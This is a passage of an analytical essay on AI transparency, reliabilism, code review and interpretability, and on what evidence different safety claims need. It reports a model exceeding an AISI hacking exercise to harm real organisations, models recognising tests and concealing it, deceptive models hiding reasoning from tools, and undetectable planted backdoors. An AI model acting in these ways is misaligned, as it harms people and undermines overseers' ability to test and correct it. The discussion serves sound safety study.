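The percentages in different rows of the table are not comparable, because the studies used different people, systems and scoring. The table therefore can't establish that performance falls as the task grows, though this is plausible. A proper test would give the same people all five tasks on the same system.

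### Where the results conflict

**Complexity.** Slack and colleagues found that people became less accurate on decision trees as the number of operations rose, and consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which needed more than about 100 operations. They also describe six experiments by Lage and others in 2018, with a total of 900 participants, in which more complicated sets of rules made people slower but not significantly less accurate. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity.

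These findings may be compatible. People can make up for extra complexity by taking more time when a task is fairly small, and the rules in Lage's experiments may have been small enough for that. In the capture-the-flag task, many people seem to have answered an easier question than the one they were asked, so the length of the specification would have made little difference. In Slack's study, only neural networks reached the highest operation counts, so the study cannot separate the effect of length from that of model type.

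Decision trees were the easiest models to follow in Slack's experiment, but presenting a specification as a tree gave the capture-the-flag participants no significant advantage. The reason may be that a person can run a tree on one input by following a single branch, but has to consider every branch to judge all runs. Bassan, Amir and Katz proved that computers can quickly answer some questions about all the decisions of a tree, but this does not make the same questions easy for people.

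Poursabzi-Sangdeh's third experiment conflicts with the other three on whether seeing the formula makes people worse at correcting mistakes. The order in which participants did the tasks seems to explain the difference. A company could copy the third experiment at almost no cost by asking its clerks to judge whether a payment looks right before they read the engine's reasons.

### Twice as many code changes

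Laboratory participants have little time and no responsibility for the result, so they may perform differently from people at work. Software companies depend on people reading explicit steps. A programmer proposes a change to the code in a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before the change becomes part of the program.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output using AI. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then AI had written about 90% of the changes. Because the developers chose when to start using AI, the researchers attribute only part of the increase to it, and their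 more cautious estimate is a rise of 46%.

Reviewers did not keep up. Over the same period:

- the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%
- the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to about 21%
- the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%

Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly. A revert depends on much more than understanding, because somebody has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change rather than repair it with another. The fall therefore doesn't show that people still understood the code well enough, or that they had never needed to read it so carefully.

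Rule 402 of the payment engine would score very well on this measure. A reviewer who saw nothing wrong with it would approve it, and the company would have no reason to revert it until an impostor asked for money. Conversely, a team may understand a change perfectly but revert it because customers dislike it. A change can also work well without anyone understanding it, and the company will discover that nobody understands it only when someone has to modify it.

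He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss defects, incidents and problems with later maintenance. They looked for another sign of trouble and found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They conclude that the evidence rules out a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. The company also had unusually favorable conditions, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

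*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that code review is also becoming thinner across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 54% fewer on other changes, than they had written on all changes in early 2024.

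Comments are also an imperfect measure of understanding. A reviewer may understand a change and have nothing to add, and comments per thousand lines will fall if the changes simply become longer. The falling share of changes that people review at all is better evidence of lost understanding, because a reviewer who never looks at a change cannot have understood it.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of developers used AI to understand changes or to guide their review. Whether this counts as human understanding depends on whether the knower is the person alone or the person together with the computer, a question Beisbart left open. Reviewers who rely on an AI summary of a change also have to check the summary, because it can be clear but wrong, and they may not discover the error without reading the code.

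Researchers could measure understanding more directly by asking a reviewer who had approved a change what the program would now do with an unusual input, or by planting a fault and seeing who found it. Two recent studies that He and colleagues cite come closer to measuring understanding directly than a count of reverts does. *More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez and others (2026), found that AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of their code. In a controlled experiment by Borg and others (2026), however, developers who took over code written with AI had no measurable extra difficulty developing it further.

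## Trust based on track record instead of transparency

People who cannot follow a computation may still be able to find out how often its results are right. Durán and Formanek base their defence of opaque simulations on this. Their computational reliabilism adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck.

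In Goldman's theory, nobody has to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek require more of scientists, who should be able to give reasons for trusting a test they rely on. Schelling's segregation model, for example, starts from a random arrangement. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, the results are worthless, so the researcher also needs reasons to trust that program. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

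### Four sources of reliability

The strongest grounds for trusting a simulation are verification, which checks its program, and validation, which compares its results with measurements of the real system. Engineers then have to judge whether the match is close enough for the intended use, which may involve conditions that nobody has measured.

Durán and Formanek's second source is robustness analysis, which checks whether different models agree. In 2010 Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One followed simulated individuals and their contacts, while the other divided the map into cells linked by travel and treated everyone in a cell as equally likely to meet. The epidemics peaked at nearly the same time, but the share of people infected was 5–10% larger in the second model because of its simpler assumption about contacts. The agreement on timing is good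 evidence that the timing is not just an accident of how either simulation represents contacts. But the comparison could not reveal a mistake in the starting conditions, because both simulations used the same ones.

The third source of trust is a history of successes and failures, for both programming techniques and whole programs. A technique that has worked well in one field may fail in another, so its history supports a new use only to the extent that the new use resembles the old one.

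Expert knowledge ranks last because an individual expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic. Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and decide whether its results fall within a plausible range. Durán and Formanek think this expertise matters more than validation in climate science, where data are scarce. But experts who judge results by plausibility can reject a surprising result that is correct, or accept an expected one produced by two errors that cancel out.

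Durán and Formanek do not measure how much each source contributes, so their theory gives no way to decide whether, for instance, close agreement between models can make up for a short history.

### From simulations to algorithms in general

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to other algorithms, including neural networks. He groups the evidence for reliability into three types of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, such as accuracy and error rates. The second is how well the algorithm incorporates accepted scientific concepts and theories, and the third is whether its results survive debate and replication among the people who use them.

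He also distinguishes reliability from a track record. A reliable algorithm would usually give true results across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. Past successes are evidence of reliability, but they can be misleading.

Durán's main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using more than 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently detected some real difference between the two sets of photographs. But nothing connected that difference to the causes of crime or to the laws that define it. Durán concludes that the score does not justify believing that anyone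 is a criminal.

Durán adds that transparency would not help, since a person could learn which facial measurements led to an answer and still have no reason to believe it. This is true, but transparency does help a critic. Durán can dismiss the network partly because he knows that it uses only facial measurements. In another case he mentions, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Tests on similar photographs would have given it a good record, but anyone who knew about the snow could have predicted that it would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf.

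A track record from one place may also not apply in another. IBM's cancer program Watson for Oncology succeeded in the US market, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark used it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' judgement. Durán accepts that an algorithm's reliability can differ between places.

### Errors that are rare but serious

In a 2020 talk, Humphreys objected that reliabilists count errors without considering how serious they are. Suppose a face-recognition algorithm used by the police makes its first mistake in 10,000 identifications, placing an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Its success rate is still 99.99%. Humphreys argues that such an error can be serious enough to stop people treating the algorithm as a source of knowledge, even though it hardly changes the rate. He calls such errors "statistically insignificant but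 serious errors".

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the Ariane 5 rocket as a real example. It broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software had tried to store a number for the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The same software had worked on the Ariane 4, which flew a different path, and the engineers had not properly checked it for the new rocket.

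Durán agrees that these errors are serious, but thinks they are a problem for every theory of when to believe an algorithm. He replies that people should respond to each error according to its cause.

| Cause of the error | Example | Durán's advice |
|---|---|---|
| A random glitch | A one-off numerical fault | Run the algorithm again, and keep trusting it if the error does not recur |
| An indicator that holds only in some conditions | Face recognition when people start wearing masks | Suspend trust until the conditions return or someone adapts the algorithm |
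| An incorrect indicator | Accuracy at spotting "criminal" faces | Replace it with a better one, and reassess the algorithm |
| A missing indicator | NarxCare, which flagged a woman as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name | Let the relevant community examine the result and overrule it if necessary |

The first piece of advice is the least convincing. A program that always gives the same output for the same input will repeat its mistakes, so an error that disappears on a rerun suggests a hardware fault. But many AI systems choose their outputs partly at random. If a system does something disastrous in one run out of 1,000, a rerun will look fine 99.9% of the time, and users will mistake a permanent tendency of the system for bad luck. Nobody can relaunch the same rocket, either. Durán accepts this about Ariane 5 and treats its failure as a case of an incorrect indicator.

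His other recommendations are sensible, but they mostly explain how to change one's mind after an error, and the Ariane engineers needed to find the fault before the launch. Durán notes that formal verification of the software would have found it, and a reliabilist can count such verification as evidence. But formal verification involves examining the program itself, so unlike a count of successful flights, it is not an alternative to transparency.

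Durán also suspects Humphreys of asking for more certainty than any theory can provide. He cites an AI system from BenevolentAI that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The drug helped many patients but could harm those with weak immune systems. Durán thinks the system is still reliable for everyone else.

Narrowing the claim in this way seems right, and it suggests a simpler answer to Humphreys, which is that users can count each kind of error separately. "Right 99.99% of the time" and "accuses an innocent person once in 10,000 identifications" can describe the same record, but a court needs to know the second figure. The serious error is then no longer insignificant, because the acceptable number of such errors may be close to zero. It is still difficult to show that they are rare enough.

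### What a clean record can support

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which for small *p* is about *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If the payment company processes 100,000 invoices a month, that allows up to 100 bad payments a month. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean trials. Even that bound may be too high for a system whose failure would be catastrophic. A bound of one in ten million would take 30 million clean trials, or 57 years at one per minute. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound from about 1 in 1,000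 to about 1.6 in 1,000.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure, that the system does not change, and that the trials have the same mix of cases as real use. The last assumption fails when someone is trying to cause an error. An impostor who discovers rule 402 will submit an invoice designed to exploit it. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a similar attack on image classifiers, in which researchers designed a small, colourful patch that anyone could print. When the patch appeared in a picture, the classifiers classified it as a toaster, whatever else the picture showed. Nobody could have predicted this from successful trials on ordinary pictures, however many there were.

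### Who relies on the result, and for what

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that Durán and Formanek attribute reliability to the computer alone, although a belief also depends on the person who reads the output. Their example is a rescue robot that helps police officers explore places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. When its screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced officer may feel certain there is a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot's radiation map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer who does not know this could walk into contaminated air.

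Suppose 5% of the robot's reports are wrong. A trained user who catches four out of five of these errors forms a false belief 1% of the time, and a user who catches none does so 5% of the time, although the robot's record is the same in both cases.

Their second criticism is that Durán and Formanek do not say how much reliability is enough. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the threshold rises with the stakes. They borrow a standard philosophical example in which someone remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays and so puts off depositing a cheque. If a late deposit would mean a small fine, it seems natural to say that this person knows the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, they ought to check first. Some philosophers reply that the stakes affect only what a person should do, not what they know. On either view, a police force deciding whether to use the robot needs stronger evidence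 when mistakes could kill people.

Most users cannot collect that evidence themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to assess the system together with the training of the people who use it. The certifiers would need a "construction model" that describes the main components, how they interact, the important design choices, and the problems the developers foresee. This is much less than full transparency, but reliabilists still need some transparency, because a certifier who knows nothing about the inside of a system will struggle to guess where it might fail, and so which trials to run.

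Koskinen's objection is about responsibility. Scientists constantly depend on work they cannot check, and many philosophers think this is acceptable only because scientists can trust the people who did the work. Trust in this sense is more than the reliance a person places on a rope, because only someone who can be held responsible can betray it. When a biologist uses a microscope she does not understand, she trusts the people who designed it. If an AI system is essentially opaque, nobody understands it well enough to take full responsibility for how it works, so a scientist who uses it has nobody to trust in this way. Koskinen says that Durán and Formanek describe scientists' actual practice well but do not address this problem.

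They could reply that people can take responsibility for testing something without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. A company can likewise take responsibility for the quality of its trials, for reporting them honestly, and for the harm its system causes. This does not fully meet Koskinen's objection, because systems can contain value judgements that no person consciously made, such as which kinds of mistake to avoid. But it gives scientists someone to trust, provided the trials are a good guide to what the system will do in use.

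### When a system can recognise a test

The payment engine's only inputs are the clerk's forty answers, so it cannot behave differently in a test than on a real invoice with the same answers. An AI agent may receive thousands of pages of text, files and replies from other computers. Testers can rarely reproduce all of it, and any difference between a test and real use could affect what the agent does.

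Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw one such effect in July 2026, when they gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then studied the model in simulated versions of the exercise (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

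A model that treats its situation as a test may behave worse because it treats the harm as unreal, or better because it treats the test as an inspection. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can behave just as badly outside a test.

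Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being tested. A clean record would fit either explanation, but it would be a good guide to behaviour in real use only if improved training were the cause.

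Monitoring a model in real use could settle some of these doubts. Developers typically have a second AI system review an agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes to plan them. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

A trial is not always invalidated when a model suspects it is being tested. The model may consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it. If it suspects this just as often in real use, the suspicion cannot make it behave differently in the two settings.

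Test recognition could greatly weaken the evidence from a track record. Suppose, as a worst case, that a trial provides no evidence when the model considers that it may be in a test. If this happened in 90% of trials, only 300 out of 3,000 failure-free trials would count. The upper bound on the failure rate would then rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3/300, or 1 in 100, and restoring the original bound would take 30,000 failure-free trials.

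A published measurement gives a milder result than this invented figure. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the auditors' tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Discarding 43% of 3,000 clean trials would leave 1,710, and an upper bound of about 1 in 570. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, evaluators can't tell how many trials they should discard.

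### METR's review

Outside reviewers can check the argument that a developer builds on such evidence. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They assessed Anthropic's conclusion that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers state that they changed none of their conclusions. A review on these terms can expose weak reasoning, but it adds no trials to the record. The certifiers that Schmidt and Blatt want would need more access than these reviewers had.

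Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a partly reliabilist argument. It cites experience with earlier models as a reason to think that severe, hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. It also lists ways this inference could be wrong, including that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

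Anthropic first argues in the report that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which is a claim about what they can do rather than how they have behaved. Limited capability is a good reason for confidence, since a system that cannot cause a catastrophe will not cause one, whatever its tendencies. However, this reason weakens as models become more capable. A clean record from a model that could do little harm is also poor evidence of how a later model will behave when it can do a great deal of harm.

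### Better tests

A reliabilist can answer that none of this is an argument for transparency. If a model can detect its tests, the tests are bad and evaluators should design better ones. The Volkswagen emissions case is a good precedent. The company sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road, without reading the software.

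Evaluators of AI systems could similarly take their test cases from real use, or compare how a model behaves in situations that look like tests with how it behaves in those that do not. The aim would be what cheema calls "evaluation invariance", meaning that the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. Evaluators could measure this without understanding how the model works, so the reliabilist is right that a model's ability to recognise tests does not by itself make full transparency necessary.

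But better tests also have limits. The AISI exercise resembled real use partly because the model had real internet access, which also let it reach real people. AISI no longer gives this access as standard. Isolating a test makes it safer but may also make it easier for the model to recognise as a test. Road tests worked well for Volkswagen's cars because one more drive did little harm, but waiting for an AI system to cause a catastrophe in real use is not an acceptable way to complete its track record.

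Training can also make a test less informative. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. If it has, a good score is weak evidence that a model is aligned.

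Evaluators also need to know whether a better test has worked. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so its behaviour and written answers may not show whether it did. Anthropic's auditors therefore used tools that examine the model's internal activity, which is a limited form of transparency. A reliabilist could treat these tools as instruments that need their own track record, without having to understand everything they measure. To build that record, however, researchers would need cases in which they already knew whether the model had recognised the test.

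## Which kind of transparency claims about AI safety need

When people call an AI system safe, they may mean that a particular output is sound, that its outputs are usually sound, or that it never does some specified thing. These claims cover one run, most runs and all runs respectively, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that could establish it | What people need to be able to inspect |
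|---|---|---|
| This output is sound | A check of the output itself | The output and the method of checking |
| Outputs are usually sound | Trials that resemble real use | Enough of the system to choose good trials |
| The system never does X | A test of every case, or an argument that covers every case | Every part of the system that could produce X |

### One output, most outputs, every output

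The first claim may need no knowledge of the system that produced the output. As Duede and Davey argue, mathematicians can know a theorem from a proof that an opaque model wrote, provided they understand the program that checked it. The same is true of other outputs that are easier to check than to produce, such as a school timetable with no clashes. But a patient can't check a recommended treatment by looking at it. A doctor would probably ask how the system arrived at it, which is a question about that run of the system.

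A track record can support the second claim, as long as the system does not behave differently when it recognises a test. Establishing the third claim requires knowing about only one property, but across all runs. Neither a track record nor a full survey of one run is enough, because a single exception elsewhere would refute "never".

A company can sometimes use the first claim to establish the third. Suppose a separate program examines each payment instruction before the bank receives it and blocks any that would go to an unconfirmed account. No such payment can then go out, even if nobody understands the engine. This works only if the check is correct, every instruction passes through it, and each instruction can be checked on its own. For example, a program that blocks single payments above $10,000 would let through twenty payments of $9,000 to the same impostor.

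### A condition that settles every case

The company can also build the check into the engine's rules. Suppose one of the clerk's forty questions asks whether someone has verified the supplier's identity by phoning a number already on file. A "yes" gives the engine the fact "identity verified". The company adds this fact as a condition to every rule that can release a payment, so one of them now reads:

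- **Rule 311 (revised).** If the invoice is valid, the account is safe and identity is verified, then release the payment.

An auditor reads the 500 rules and confirms that every rule that releases a payment requires "identity verified", and that no rule can conclude "identity verified". It follows that the rules can't release a payment unless "identity verified" is supplied from outside them.

1. The engine can release a payment only by applying one of the releasing rules.
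2. Each of those rules requires "identity verified".
3. Every fact in the engine is either one of the clerk's answers or the conclusion of a rule.
4. Since no rule concludes "identity verified", that fact can come only from the clerk.

So the engine never releases a payment unless the clerk has answered "yes". This holds in all 2<sup>40</sup> starting cases, including the roughly 550 billion in which the clerk answered "no". Reading the rules at a minute each takes a little over eight hours, and a text search would finish almost at once.

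The auditor does not need to understand the other rules or how they interact. Rule 402 still wrongly treats every government body's account as safe, but it can no longer get an impostor paid without the phone call. If the company changed 60 rules a week, as DEC did with XCON, the auditor would only need to read those 60 to know the guarantee still held.

However, the guarantee can only cover what the engine can represent. The company wants never to pay an impostor, but the engine has no term for "impostor". The closest it has is "identity verified", which a clerk enters and may get wrong. If 200 impostors submit invoices each year and clerks wrongly verify one in fifty, the company will pay four of them a year without violating the guarantee.

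The argument also assumes that the software applies the rules correctly and that nobody can add facts or send money in some other way. An engine that never paid anyone would still satisfy the guarantee, so the company needs separate evidence that honest suppliers get paid.

The guarantee is still useful because it narrows down where the company has to look for a fault. Before the change, any combination of the 500 rules might have let an impostor through. After it, the fault has to be in the phone call, the clerk's answer or the software that runs the rules.

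### Weights that anyone can read

The auditor's method works because the engine has a written term for the relevant fact. A trained neural network has no such terms. Each of its units, or neurons, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. Training sets the weights automatically.

Anyone with the file can read a model's weights, though reading 35 billion of them at one per second would take about 1,100 years. Interpreting them is also difficult, because a weight of 0.0173 between two neurons is not a statement about anything. Beisbart's super-scientist, Susan, could check every multiplication in a network's run and still not know what the numbers stood for.

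Humphreys called this representational opacity in his later work. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) traces it to two sources. A network's representations are implicit, so people have to infer what they refer to, often without knowing how to do so. They are also distributed, meaning that many neurons together represent one feature and each neuron helps to represent many features. In an ordinary scientific model, by contrast, one variable usually stands for one thing, such as temperature.

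Ratti replies that this opacity blocks only some goals. In cancer genomics, biologists cannot turn a large model into an explanation of how the parts of a cell interact to cause a tumour. They can still use the model to sort tumours into types, because they can check its classifications against clinical and laboratory measurements. The comparable safety claim is only that a system's outputs are usually sound. Ratti also warns that a tool can change scientists' aims, as biologists who rely on such models may come to value prediction over explanation. Safety researchers could likewise settle for the claims their tools can support.

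In 2022 the philosopher Florian Boge distinguished two dimensions of a network's opacity. People may not know what it has learned, and they may not know how it learned it. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, draw a similar line and concentrate on the learning. At each step, training changes every weight according to one short rule:

new weight = old weight − ε × (slope of the loss for that weight)

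The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, the slope is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, and ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. Duede and Davey see nothing mysterious in this, since students in a first course often program the procedure themselves. Stein and Raidl agree that researchers have full access to it, but argue that they still cannot anticipate what it will do. They give three reasons:

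- **Starting weights.** Researchers draw these at random. Changing one parameter of the distribution they draw from can decide whether training succeeds or never settles.
- **Feedback.** The slope for each weight depends on all the other weights, so every update changes the conditions for the next.
- **Training data.** In one experiment, an invisible change to a single training image reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

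Stein and Raidl conclude that learning is opaque because of the process itself, not because of lack of access or the limits of human thought. They are right about access. But their main evidence is that experts cannot foresee the effects of training without running it, and someone who could run it in her head would not have that problem. So human limits still seem to be part of the explanation.

They also suspect that making networks less opaque may be a "pipe dream" unless developers build interpretable systems from the start. The difficulty of predicting training does not imply this. Biologists can work out how a heart pumps blood without being able to retrace its evolution, and people might similarly work out what a finished network does without being able to say how training produced it.

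### What single neurons do

For several years, attempts to interpret trained networks neuron by neuron had little success. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability because the rater could form no hypothesis about what it did. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

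In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong. He had started the OpenAI project and works at the interpretability company Goodfire. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he calls these its two poles. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

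Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one concept and grew to cover related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The best-known mixed neuron, in an image model, responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both have in common.

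The percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict judge could count as three jobs. Cammarata asks readers to treat the figures as a rough guide.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does. A separate model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is easy, since most random text is unrelated to what a given neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its output with values simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.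 They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John, and it adds the name "John" both times. It would look like a mixture of concepts if one considered only what makes it fire.

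These findings count more against Humphreys's claim that representations are implicit than against his claim that they are distributed. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a reader could make sense of them.

### From neurons to the whole network

The news report on Cammarata's essay quotes Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers the optimistic reading little more than a hunch. It also quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may be compatible, because someone can know what most of the parts do separately while understanding very little of what they do together.

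Anyone can read the payment engine's 500 rules, but rules 311 and 402, which each looked reasonable, together caused it to pay an impostor. Someone who knew what every neuron does would be in roughly the same position as someone who has read every rule once. They would still need to find out whether any combination of neurons produces the behaviour they fear.

The unexplained remainder also matters more for some claims than for others. A network with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2–4% would leave 40,000 to 80,000 poles unexplained. That gap may be tolerable when explaining typical outputs, but a claim that the network never does something could be false because of a single unexplained pole.

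Size makes the problem worse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active to predict text almost as well as before. It allowed loss, a measure of prediction error, to rise by 2.9%, the increase Tigges and colleagues had found after switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they tested in one model. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

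At one per second, reading descriptions of 286,000 neurons would take more than three days for a single token and about four and a half years for an answer of 500 tokens. Some questions may take much less work, because a particular behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons and software can search the descriptions. Still, larger models have not become easier to survey, even though their neurons have become relatively sparser.

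Descriptions of neurons may also fail on inputs that nobody has tried. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the field's founders hoped to anticipate problems before they appeared in use, perhaps even in models that did not yet exist. Researchers start a neuron's description from texts that made it fire. If only a very unusual phrase brings out a neuron's second role, and no text in the collection contains that phrase, the description will omit that role. Tigges and colleagues partly address this problem, because their agents wrote new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. But the agents wrote those texts from the descriptions, so they would tend to look for more of the role they already knew.

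### Tracing one output

Tracing how a network produced one output is a more modest aim. In the method Anthropic (2025) describes, researchers first identify features, which are interpretable building blocks of the computation, and then work out the circuits through which the features interact. In one example, a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found features for Texas that were active between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

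The features in that work came from a second model trained to imitate parts of the first, and an imitation can be wrong. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead traced outputs through the network's own neurons. They found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features extracted by one common kind of trained tool, so researchers may not need an imitation.

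Another method translates a network's internal state into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a list of internal values and a second copy to rebuild the values from the description. The second copy's task is harder when the description leaves out information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested but did not write this.

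The training rewards descriptions for helping the second copy, and does not directly reward them for being true or easy to understand. A false sentence could still help if both copies had learned to use it as a code, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Tracing picks out the few steps that mattered in one run of a network, as working backwards from "release" did for the clerk. It can also mislead, as the trace that showed only rule 87 misled the clerk. The Texas experiment improves on a bare trace because the researchers changed a step and saw what happened. But its result covers only that question and a few like it, and a claim about all cases would need much more evidence.

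### Best-case and worst-case inspection

In a 2022 essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger ranked kinds of transparency by how hard they are to achieve and how much they would let people conclude. The lowest kind, best-case inspection, means being able to find something true and useful about how a trained model works, so one discovery is enough. Worst-case inspection means being able to establish that a model contains nothing of some dangerous kind, which requires assurance that nothing of that kind has been missed.

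Hubinger ranked worst-case inspection as even harder for a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training to pursue other aims later, because such a model might hide its reasoning from the tools. He therefore thought it might be easier to monitor training and catch deception before it developed. He ranked transparency tools as hardest to build if they had to keep working even when developers trained models against them.

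Most successes so far are of the best-case kind. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of altered models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that had been trained into the altered ones. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about hacking, and most seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This is useful evidence against a safety claim, because a model that fails every question about hacking may still contain the answers. But an auditor who finds one hidden behaviour still does not know whether there are others.

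Access alone cannot provide that assurance either, because cryptographers proved in 2022, under standard assumptions, that even full access to a network's weights may not reveal behaviour that someone has planted in it. The proof does not establish how often ordinary training would produce behaviour that is just as hard to detect.

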